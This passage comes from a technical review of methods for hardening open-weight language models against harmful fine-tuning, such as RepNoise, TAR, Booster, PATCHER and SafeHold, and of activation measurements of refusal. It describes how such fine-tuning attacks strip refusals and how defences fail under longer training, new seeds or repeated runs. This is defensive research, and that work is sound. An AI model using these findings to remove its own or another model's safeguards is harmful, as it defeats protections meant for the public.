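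The templates overlap. Zloczower and colleagues themselves list one method, AntiDote, under bounded disturbances in their table but under simulated attacks in their text.

### Bounded disturbances

The first template asks the model to stay safe under the worst disturbance $\delta$ from some limited set $\Delta$:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

This is close to the min-max objective for training with disturbed activations, but here the disturbance represents the effect of later fine-tuning instead of a jailbreak. The disturbance can apply to the activations or the weights.

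Vaccine, from 2024, disturbs the activations. Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, so a model that refuses despite such shifts should keep refusing for longer. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write the disturbance to the attention output $h_l$ at layer $l$ as

$$\delta_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{h_l} L_{\text{safe}}}{\|\nabla_{h_l} L_{\text{safe}}\|}$$

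The gradient gives the direction in which refusals weaken fastest, and $\rho$ sets the length of the shift. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and $\rho = 2$, the shift is $(1.2, 1.6)$. The trainer adds the shift at every layer, recomputes the refusal loss and updates the weights to lower it.

Vaccine gave some protection against the weakest attack in Rosati and colleagues' tests and almost none against stronger ones. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate, the harmfulness score was 0.28 with Vaccine and 0.47 without it. After 10,000 examples, the scores were 0.73 with Vaccine and 0.74 without it.

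Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA), a method from 2025, perturbs the model's weights during safety training. It first runs a trial round of harmful fine-tuning to find out which safety examples the model forgets. It then trains on the forgotten and remembered examples as two groups, with more emphasis on whichever group the model currently handles worse.

### Removing harmful information

A model may refuse a request and still hold everything it needs to answer. The second template tries to remove that material:

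$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$$

Subtracting $L_h$ makes harmful answers less likely, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the activations on harmful text. In Representation Noising (RepNoise), this penalty measures how far the activations at each layer are from Gaussian noise. If the activations were noise, they would carry no information about the text, and later training would have little useful structure to start from.

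These are Rosati and colleagues' harmfulness scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat after harmful fine-tuning. Every version scored 0.05 beforehand.

| Defence | 1,000 examples, lowest learning rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 1,000 examples, highest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise without the noise penalty | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
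| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The noise penalty evidently provides most of the protection. The protection disappeared when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers during hardening, so the defence also has to change the early layers.

RepNoise had little effect on the model's other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 46% to 45%, and the model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did. It also resisted fine-tuning on types of harm left out of the hardening data. But the examples of those harms came from the same dataset, BeaverTails, and harmful questions from another source could break the defence. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that higher learning rates and more data can also defeat it.

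### Simulating later training

Developers can also rehearse the attack. The third template applies some simulated harmful training to the model and penalises the result:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

Booster, published in 2025, simulates a single step of length $\epsilon$ and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss:

$$R = L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|}$$

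A small step of length $\epsilon$ lowers the harmful loss by about $\epsilon$ times the length of the harmful gradient. With a gradient of length 2 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss falls by about 0.2. If Booster's training shortens the gradient to 0.5, the same step lowers the loss by about 0.05. Booster therefore trains the model toward weights where harmful training starts slowly.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, refine this idea. They define the sharpness of the harmful loss as the most that it can fall within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, and they estimate it with one simulated step, as Booster does. The difference is that Antibody adjusts the strength of the penalty at every update:

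$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; \frac{a_t - \nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\right)$$

Here $a_t$ is the minimum progress the update should make in reducing sharpness. Suppose $\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}$ has length 1 and $a_t = 0.2$. If its dot product with the alignment gradient is 0.3, ordinary alignment already makes enough progress and $\lambda_t$ is zero. If the dot product is −0.3, $\lambda_t$ is 0.5. With a constant $\lambda_t$, the update is the same as Booster's.

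Antibody also has a second stage during the customer's fine-tuning, which gives less weight to examples that look harmful. Nguyen and colleagues report that the full method reduces the damage and improves performance on the customer's task. Someone who downloads the weights can skip the second stage, so that result applies to fine-tuning services and not to released models.

Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine's disturbance with Booster's penalty in one training step, which took about four times as much computation as ordinary alignment. They then fine-tuned the hardened Llama-2-7B models on 500 harmful examples. All the models refused every test request before this fine-tuning, but afterwards the hybrid refused only 20%, compared with 30% for Vaccine alone and 50% for Booster alone. The hybrid still had the best score from an automated content filter, at 0.315 compared with 0.411 for Vaccine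 and 0.401 for Booster (lower is safer).

Akram and colleagues suggest that, in the hybrid, Vaccine mainly makes the content safer while Booster preserves refusals. But the test used only ten prompts and had no undefended model for comparison, and the same hybrid refused 40% of prompts in a second run instead of 20%. The clearest result is that all three models lost at least half their refusals after one pass over a small harmful dataset.

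Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), proposed by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates 64 attack steps instead of one. It samples attacks from a varied set, runs each on a copy of the model, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. Calculating exactly how the original weights influenced the copy would take a lot of computation, so TAR computes the gradient at the copy's weights and applies it to the original. A separate loss term preserves the model's general abilities.

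How well the protection lasts depends much on what the penalty measures. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to raise the attacker's loss, it learned to block the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attack then recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over possible tokens eventually produced protection that lasted through the whole simulated attack.

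TAR's best results concern dangerous knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly without a defence. With TAR, accuracy averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, where guessing would give 25%, and no rival method kept it below 61%. The cost was high, as accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. For refusals the benefit was much smaller. Jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and the score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. (The paper's text gives 61.7% where its table gives 63.9%.)

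### Tying harmful learning to a loss of ability

The last template adds a term that links the harmful loss to the loss on ordinary tasks:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$$

SEAM, a 2026 method for "self-destructive" models, does this by making the two gradients point in opposite directions. Its coupling term is the cosine of the angle between $\nabla L_h$ and $\nabla L_c$, which training pushes towards −1. By the one-step formula, if both gradients have length 1 and the cosine is −0.8, a harmful step of size 0.1 raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08. The same kind of conflict between gradients makes ordinary fine-tuning damage refusals. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and raises the harmful loss directly.

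Two methods aim to make a model less useful if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that fine-tuning away this habit should also damage its ability to follow instructions. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation after that step.

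The gradients of SEAM's two losses are opposed only near the released weights. Both gradients change as fine-tuning moves the model, and SEAM has no mechanism to keep them opposed.

### Retests of RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues checked whether RepNoise and TAR held up under small changes to the tests their developers had originally used. They tested the models those developers had released, using only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed each method could resist.

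A re-test of RepNoise used the original code, data and settings but shuffled the order of the fine-tuning examples and ran the attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new results. At the two higher learning rates, however, the most harmful run scored almost the same as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. New random seeds could also make TAR fail. Other small changes, such as a different implementation of the same training procedure or a different prompt format in the test, altered the results substantially too.

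An average over runs is therefore the wrong measure of security for released weights, because anyone who wants a harmful model can repeat the training and keep the most harmful result. If one run in five succeeds, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one success.

Qi and colleagues looked mainly at TAR's protection of dangerous knowledge, because its reported benefit for refusals was marginal. They conclude that developers should state exactly which attacks a defence resists, rather than call it durable in general.

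### The continued-training test

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the same attack continues for longer. Bounded disturbances and short simulations cover only the region near the released weights, and continued training can move the weights outside it.

A toy case shows why a short test could mislead. Suppose the harmful loss depends on one weight $w$ as $2 - w^2$, and hardening has placed $w$ at 0.01, where the slope is almost zero. Each training step of size 0.1 multiplies $w$ by 1.2. After 10 steps the loss has fallen by only 0.004, so the defence looks effective, but after 25 steps it has fallen from 2 to 1.09. Zloczower and colleagues present such a plateau as one possible mechanism and do not claim that every method creates one. The fourth-power law gives a similar reason to distrust short tests.

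They hardened four chat models, Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, with six methods: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method that disturbs the weights. They then fine-tuned the hardened models and the undefended originals with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. They used three learning rates, which made 72 runs on hardened models. Each run took three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points in each run, an automated judge scored answers to 1,000 held-out harmful requests from 0 to 1, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured general ability.

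Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. A model that became only slightly more harmful would still be well protected, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

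Models that became harmful often remained useful. At the highest learning rate, Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness, while its accuracy on the ability test rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. In other runs, the attack also reduced the model's ability. Zephyr with CTRAP rose from 0.028 to 0.521 in harmfulness, and its accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, far short of the collapse that CTRAP is designed to cause. The accuracy of Qwen3 with VAA collapsed from 45.5% to 25.5%, which is about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

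The one clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But hardening had already cut the model's accuracy to 42.5%, from 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and at the highest learning rate it ended at 37.8%. VAA may have protected Zephyr partly by making it less capable overall. It protected the other three models less, so the result may depend on how the method interacts with Zephyr.

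The test has several limits. Each run used a single random seed, and all runs used the same dataset and training loss. The researchers adapted the unlearning method from one designed for a different purpose, and they chose the settings for four of the defences partly by using the same ability questions on which they later reported results. They did not test any method that removes harmful information, so the results provide no direct evidence about RepNoise. They did not test SEAM either. The attack was also limited to three passes, and VAA might fail on Zephyr if training continued.

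Some of the methods were also tested against a harder attack than they were designed for. Vaccine and Booster come from research on fine-tuning services, where harmful examples are usually a small part of a customer's data and the provider decides how long to train.

### The value of delay

Supporters of hardening can reply that a defence doesn't have to last forever. Rosati and colleagues call a defence viable if breaking it takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Tamirisa and colleagues also assume an attacker with limited compute, because someone with enough compute for a large share of the original training could build an unprotected model from scratch. Qi and colleagues accept that these methods may increase the resources an attacker needs in some cases. They compare the problem to certifying safes, where one standard rating means that a safe resists an expert with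 common tools for 15 minutes.

This is a reasonable standard, but the defences in the continued-training test mostly fail it. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model. The entire attack was 3,375 LoRA steps on models of 7 or 8 billion weights, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining. A delay of a few hundred steps would not make such an attack impractical for anyone.

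The resources needed for training may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or activations instead, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning it.

Delaying the loss of protection is more useful when the developer controls the training. A fine-tuning service can limit the number of steps, so a defence that lasts 500 steps may be enough. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters doesn't want to remove the model's refusals and will stop training once the letters are good enough. Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise reduced the damage from the harmless and obedience-training examples in Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, so hardening could help such users even if it can't stop a determined attacker.

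Such users still need the hardened model to learn their task, and it may not. In one comparison, models were fine-tuned with LoRA on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples. Those that had first received ordinary refusal training reached 16.0% accuracy on maths, but those hardened with Booster reached only 4.3% to 8.0%.

### Longer simulated attacks

That comparison comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which tries to fix the weakness of short simulations by making them longer. Its method, PATCHER, alternates between attack and defence. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original model on refusals for 1,000 steps with the loss

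$$\alpha L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, training gives equal weight to refusal by the model in its current state and refusal after the attack. The cycle repeats 15 times. Using each $\delta$ for many training steps makes long simulations practical, and the whole process took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training.

The main test fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. These are the attack success rates afterwards on three sets of harmful requests:

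| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

None of the three older methods beat ordinary refusal training. TAR's very poor result may be partly due to how the researchers retrained it. On Llama-3-8B, where they used the released TAR model, TAR did better than refusal training on two of the three tests. PATCHER again did best, but its rates of 56.4%, 26.0% and 55.5% were much higher than on the small model.

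The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on the judge. Under the main judge, the attack success rate averaged over the three tests was 20.9% with PATCHER and 51.1% with ordinary refusal training, a 59% reduction. PATCHER also ranked first under four other judges, but the reductions were only 22% to 27%. Those smaller gaps were similar to the variation between PATCHER's runs.

Longer simulations did help. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and much more with 300, after which the gains diminished. The paper explains this with an upper bound on the error in the defender's gradient:

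$$\eta\bigl(M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\bigr)$$

$T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the other constants describe the curvature and relative size of the gradients. Longer simulations shrink the second term. But for a real attack of 2,000 steps, increasing the simulation from 50 to 300 steps lowers the bound by at most 13%, whatever the constants are, so the bound does not explain such a large improvement. It also assumes that the simulated and real attacks use the same data and learning rate.

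PATCHER answers part of the criticism from Zloczower and colleagues by showing that a defence can hold against attacks longer than the ones it simulates. Its simulated attacks lasted 300 steps, but it still protected the model after 2,000 steps of a real attack, and its lead over the other methods held as the attack grew longer. The protection also extended to some jailbreaks. GCG, an automated search for adversarial text, succeeded 15.0% of the time with PATCHER and 53.5% of the time after ordinary refusal training.

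The protection weakened when the attack differed from the simulation in other ways. With harmful examples from a different source, the attack's success rate on AdvBench was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% after ordinary refusal training. At five times the learning rate, the average success rate over the three tests rose to 64.4%. When the attacker used a different kind of training loss, PATCHER had no consistent advantage. Larger fine-tuning datasets also weakened the protection. The developer has to choose all these features of the simulation before release, so longer simulations cover only one of the attacker's choices.

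PATCHER's main test is also milder than the continued-training test, which used 9,000 harmful examples and no harmless ones. Zloczower and colleagues did not include PATCHER among their six methods, and its performance under that much harmful data is unknown.

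## What measurements of activations show after defensive training

Many studies compare a model's activations before and after training to see what a defence changed. They often find that refusal-related activations change less when the defence works. This is weak evidence about why the defence works, because some defences directly hold these activations in place and others may preserve them as a side effect.

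### The measurements and what they can miss

A probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's activations. The usual kind computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ from an activation $x$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. Researchers often score it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

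A probe can detect information even if the model doesn't use it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted separate probes to three models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The probes' AUC stayed above 0.97 in the later layers, although the fine-tuned models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests on one test. Because each model had its own probe, the result doesn't show that the information stayed in the same form.

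A frozen probe, fitted once to the original model, is a stricter test, but its result depends on the token position. Cao and colleagues found that, after harmless fine-tuning, such a probe could still separate the two kinds of request using activations at the request. At the last formatting token before the answer, the probe's output changed as refusals weakened. Researchers who measured only that token might conclude that the model was losing the distinction. The difference between the two positions also appeared with refitted probes, non-linear probes and requests of matched length.

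Another common measurement is the angle between the refusal direction before training, $r_0$, and the one recomputed afterwards, $r_1$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_0 \cdot r_1}{\|r_0\|\,\|r_1\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means no rotation, and a cosine of 0.5 means a rotation of 60 degrees. The angle doesn't depend on length, so the gap between harmful and harmless activations could shrink to almost nothing without changing the angle. An activation's projection onto the original direction, $\hat r_0 \cdot x$, detects this shrinkage but not changes perpendicular to that direction.

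Researchers estimate how many directions separate harmful from harmless requests by applying singular value decomposition to the differences in activations between paired requests. This gives perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation in the differences each explains. A large first component means one direction summarises the differences well. But the paired requests may also differ in topic, length or style, and a component can be large without influencing the model's answer.

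The logit lens reads token predictions from middle layers. It takes an activation from, say, layer 20 of 32 and feeds it directly into the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities. The result is a rough estimate of what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The final step was trained on last-layer activations, so readings from earlier layers can be meaningless.

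### A rotation that leaves requests separable

A toy model shows how these measurements can disagree. Each request has an activation of two numbers, and fine-tuning moves only the harmful requests.

| Requests | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 1) and (4, −1) | (3, 5) and (3, 3) |
| Harmless | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |

The difference between the averages has changed from (4, 0) to (3, 4). The cosine between these vectors is 0.6, so the refusal direction has rotated by 53 degrees. The average projection of harmful requests onto the original direction has fallen from 4 to 3. Yet a frozen probe that labels a request harmful when the first number exceeds 2 still classifies every request correctly.

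Whether the model still refuses depends on the later layers. If they produce a refusal when the first number exceeds 2, the model's refusals have not changed. If they produce one when the first number minus the second exceeds 2, the model used to refuse both harmful requests, where the differences were 3 and 5, and now answers both, because the differences are −2 and 0. The angle, the projection and the probe are the same in both cases.

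A stable average projection also doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests. If fine-tuning had moved these requests to (4, 4) and (4, 2), their average projection would still be 4, but the model would answer both under the subtraction rule.

### How safety training arranges activations

In an early study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain and colleagues examined how safety training changes a model. Their synthetic data combined a task, such as designing something, with a safe or unsafe object. They found that three kinds of safety training made small weight changes that moved unsafe inputs towards the null space of the weights, the set of inputs that a weight matrix turns into zero. Safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters, and jailbreaks produced activations closer to those of safe inputs. The researchers checked parts of this account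 on two Llama models, and it fits the later finding that jailbreaks shift activations away from the refusal direction. However, the synthetic tasks are much simpler than real requests.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested whether training with perturbed activations changes how a model represents refusal. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: one with only its ordinary safety training, one trained further with perturbed embeddings, and one trained further with perturbations at layer 4. For each version, they computed the differences in activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in 100 pairs, then decomposed those differences.

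| Version | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 49.43% | 4.76% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 43.76% | 4.79% |
| Disturbed layer-4 activations | About 54% | About 20% |

Abbas and colleagues had expected the disturbances to disperse refusal over many directions. They describe the result as a more concentrated representation, since the first two components of the layer-4 version explain about 74% of the variation. The first component explains somewhat more of the variation than in the ordinary model, but the second, which a single direction leaves out, explains about four times as much. The first component is ten times as large as the second in the ordinary model and less than three times as large in the layer-4 version.

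The practical effect is uncertain. When Abbas and colleagues deleted each model's own refusal direction, the ordinary version still refused 20.4% of harmful requests and the layer-4 version 16.9%. They conclude that the layer-4 version is more vulnerable to this attack, but the confidence intervals overlap. The version trained with disturbed embeddings refused 38.1%, clearly more than either, although its components looked much like the ordinary model's. The spread over components therefore did not predict how well refusals survived the attack.

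The harmful and harmless instructions were also poorly matched. One pair consisted of a request for a hacking script and a request for health tips, so the components may partly represent programming and health instead of harm. The study used only one base model and had no control version given the same extra training without disturbances.

### Refusal structure after ten harmful examples

Most later studies measure what fine-tuning does to refusal structure that already exists. Asif and Amiri began with a refusal cone, a set of several directions that each influence refusal, which they extracted from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $B_0$, they tracked several quantities as the model trained on ten synthetic harmful examples:

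- Projection size is the length of $B_0^\top h$ for the activation $h$ of a harmful request, scaled to start at 1.
- Alignment is the cosine between $h$ and its projection into the space spanned by the cone.
- Drift compares that space with one re-extracted from the fine-tuned model. It is 0 if the two spaces coincide.
- Interference is the share of an update's length that falls inside the original refusal space.

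They also measured how evenly harmful requests used the cone's directions. The table gives the values at the start and at the last checkpoint, for ordinary fine-tuning and their defence, RefusalGuard.

| Measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection size | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
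| Share of the most-used direction | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

Ordinary fine-tuning shrank the refusal-related part of the activations by about a third and rotated the space it occupied. Before fine-tuning, the model used four directions almost equally to represent harmful requests, but afterwards it relied mainly on one. The damage was greatest around layer 16 of the model's 32.

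Asif and Amiri treat these changes as several mechanisms that jointly weaken refusal, but the measures overlap. They define alignment as the length of the projection divided by the length of the whole activation. Alignment fell to 69% of its starting value and the projection fell to 68%, so the two are nearly the same measurement. An alignment of 0.91 would mean that four directions contain 83% of the activation's squared length, which is surprisingly high for a vector that also has to represent topic and grammar. The trend is therefore more credible than the absolute values.

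### A penalty on movement in the refusal space

RefusalGuard turns the measurement into a training rule. It freezes the original model and learns small edits to the activations at chosen layers and tokens. If an edit changes $h$ to $\tilde h$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\bigl\|P(\tilde h - h)\bigr\|^2, \qquad P = B_0B_0^\top$$

averaged over the edited tokens and added up over the layers. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of the edit inside the refusal space. If that space is the first axis of a two-dimensional model, an edit of $(0.5, 2)$ costs $0.25\lambda$. The larger movement along the second axis costs nothing, so the model can use it to learn the task.

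In the main experiments on ten harmful examples, attacks on Llama succeeded 69% to 75% of the time after ordinary LoRA training and at most 2% of the time with RefusalGuard. These rates don't match those in the table above, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. RefusalGuard also reduced accuracy on maths problems from 76.0% to 67.0%.

RefusalGuard reduced task accuracy less when the training data was harmless. After training on medical questions, accuracy on the task was 79.2% with LoRA and 77.5% with RefusalGuard, and attack success was 33% to 38% with LoRA and 4.0% to 5.2% with RefusalGuard. The paper reports no over-refusal rates.

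The same kind of activation editing with $\lambda = 0$ is a better control for RefusalGuard than LoRA, because LoRA changes the model's weights and RefusalGuard doesn't. Attack success fell from 41% at $\lambda = 0$ to 12% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 7% at $\lambda = 0.5$, so the penalty seems to contribute a good deal of protection.

However, two safety scores for the defended Llama can't both be accurate measures of harmful compliance. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, only 0.85% of attacks succeeded, yet 21% of the model's answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. The size of the gain is uncertain until someone explains the difference.

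### Rotation during harmless fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured a single refusal direction at each layer rather than a cone of directions. They trained three chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue, recomputed the direction at several checkpoints and compared it with the original. The direction rotated in all three models, most sharply during the first pass over the data. The rotation tended to grow with depth in the two Llama models and was greatest in the middle layers of Qwen2-7B.

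Their method, ProCon, penalises changes in the projection of each training token's activation onto the original direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\hat r^{(l)}\cdot x_j^{(l)} - \hat r^{(l)}\cdot x_{j,0}^{(l)}\right|$$

Here $x_j^{(l)}$ is the current activation at token $j$ and layer $l$, and $x_{j,0}^{(l)}$ is the original model's. One version applies a light penalty throughout training. Another applies a strong penalty at the start, when the direction rotates fastest, and then switches to ordinary fine-tuning. These are the average attack success rates over six tests, judged by stock refusal phrases:

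| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.12% | 5.73% | 18.91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.18% | 71.30% | 69.09% |
| Light penalty, last layer only | 48.33% | 69.67% | 46.09% |
| Light penalty, all layers | 28.82% | 62.70% | 36.27% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.49% | 37.88% | 33.52% |
| The same, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.88% | 9.15% | 17.58% |

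Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning. The early penalty's protection lasted after the penalty ended, unlike that of the KL penalty in Soligo and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, which protected the model only while it was applied.

As expected, the methods reduced the rotation, and the version with the strong early penalty and the safety examples reduced it most. Du and colleagues consider this compelling support for their view that rotation is a main cause of the damage. But the safety examples also helped reduce the rotation, and they can teach refusals in other ways. On Llama-2, safety examples without any penalty lowered the attack success rate to 35.27%. The other two models were not tested this way, so the penalty's contribution to their final results is unknown.

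With the same safety examples, a method that doesn't constrain the refusal direction had attack success rates of 11.03% on Llama-3 and 20.91% on Qwen2, only two to three percentage points higher than ProCon's. This method first trains the parts of the model where changes damage safety least. Constraining the refusal direction is evidently not the only way to get most of the benefit.

### SafeHold and the harmfulness direction

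ProCon and RefusalGuard both constrain quantities closely related to the ones they report afterwards. SafeHold, the method that Tian and colleagues propose, offers a more independent test because its loss contains no activations. A provider chooses eight harmful requests and one standard refusal, and adds two terms to the customer's task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{first}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{refusal}}$$

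$L_{\text{first}}$ is a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions for the first answer token close to the original model's on the eight requests. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the whole refusal, so it is a form of safety supervision.

Tian and colleagues trained five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on requests for malicious code. The attack success rate averaged 95.08% without a defence and 23.05% with SafeHold, which was lower than the original models' 52.03%. With SafeHold, the models fully refused an average of 2.73% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 4.34% for the original models.

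The researchers used 48 harmful and 48 harmless requests to find a harmfulness direction in each model. Harmful fine-tuning rotated this direction by an average of 54.4 degrees without SafeHold and 20.4 degrees with it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the angles were 72 and 26 degrees. Because the loss did not constrain these angles, the results are stronger evidence that safer behaviour and stable activations tend to occur together than they would be if it had.

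The recovery of refusal openings is less independent of the training objective. Both safety terms train the model to begin with a refusal, so some recovery was almost certain. The researchers added up the probabilities of 22 common refusal openings, such as an apology. The total was 0.52 to 0.92 in the original models, 0.03 to 0.07 after undefended training and 0.34 to 0.77 with SafeHold, which recovered 63% to 83% of the drop.

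In a separate experiment with no defence, a Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful programming data gave refusal openings a probability of at least 0.9 on 32 harmful requests, but still went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. This helps to explain why SafeHold supervises the whole refusal. Training with the KL penalty but supervising only the first refusal token gave an average attack success rate of 61.68%.

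Tian and colleagues also used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16, the readings for all three versions were mostly unrelated word fragments. In the last ten layers, the readings included "I" and "cannot" for the original model, "Sure" and "here" for the undefended model, and "sorry" and "but" for SafeHold. These layers are close to the output, and their predictions largely repeat what the answer already shows.

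The study's evidence on individual neurons is weaker than it looks, because chance could produce similar figures. The researchers selected 1,498 to 4,524 neurons per model that were unusually active on harmful requests. Undefended training lowered the activation of 44% to 55% of them, and 63% to 77% of those were more active with SafeHold than without it. If two training runs changed each neuron's activation independently, with increases and decreases equally likely, half the neurons would become less active in the first run. Their changes would fall, on average, at the 25th percentile of possible changes, so 75% of these neurons would be more active after the other run than after the first.

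### Stable activations in unsafe models

How far a model's activations drift during fine-tuning does not seem to explain why it stops refusing harmful requests. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its activations could move from the original. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance stayed at about 35, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. A similar limit on the weights also failed to preserve refusals. Harmless training moved both the activations and the weights further than these harmful runs did.

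The total distance that activations move therefore does not reliably indicate how safe a model is. A small movement can affect safety a great deal if later layers respond strongly to it, and a large one may affect only the task. This fits the earlier result for LDIFS, which penalised activation changes of every kind and had no effect on emergent misalignment.

Lu and colleagues then held activations in place on a few harmful requests only. Their method penalises the squared distance between the new and original activations at the last token of each request. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 10% harmful examples in the training data, the layer they chose made a dramatic difference:

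| Layer held in place | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| 2 | 76.8% |
| 30 | 55.9% |
| 32, the last | 5.8% |

If a middle layer's activations are fixed, the layers after it can still learn to turn them into a harmful answer. Only the step that computes token probabilities follows the last layer, so holding the last layer's activation in place comes close to fixing the model's first output token on those requests. The result is useful as a defence, but it is more like the first-token constraint than a discovery about how the model represents harm.

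ProCon's results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, because penalising all layers protected better than penalising only the last one. But ProCon holds one projection per token and layer steady, mostly on harmless training data, while Lu and colleagues hold a whole vector steady on harmful requests. Fixing a single projection at the last layer still lets activations change in thousands of other directions, which can change the output.

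Constraining the last layer also protects a model less than Lu and colleagues suggest. Their method kept harmful answers below 10% in their tests, even with a single harmful request as the anchor. But when Tian and colleagues tested it with entirely harmful training data and a learning rate 20 times higher, the average attack success rate was 73.06%. The penalty may have been too weak to keep the activations from shifting in that test. Even if it was strong enough, fixing the first token leaves the rest of the answer unconstrained, a weakness that SafeHold addresses with full refusals.

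### Why agreement between geometry and behaviour is weak evidence

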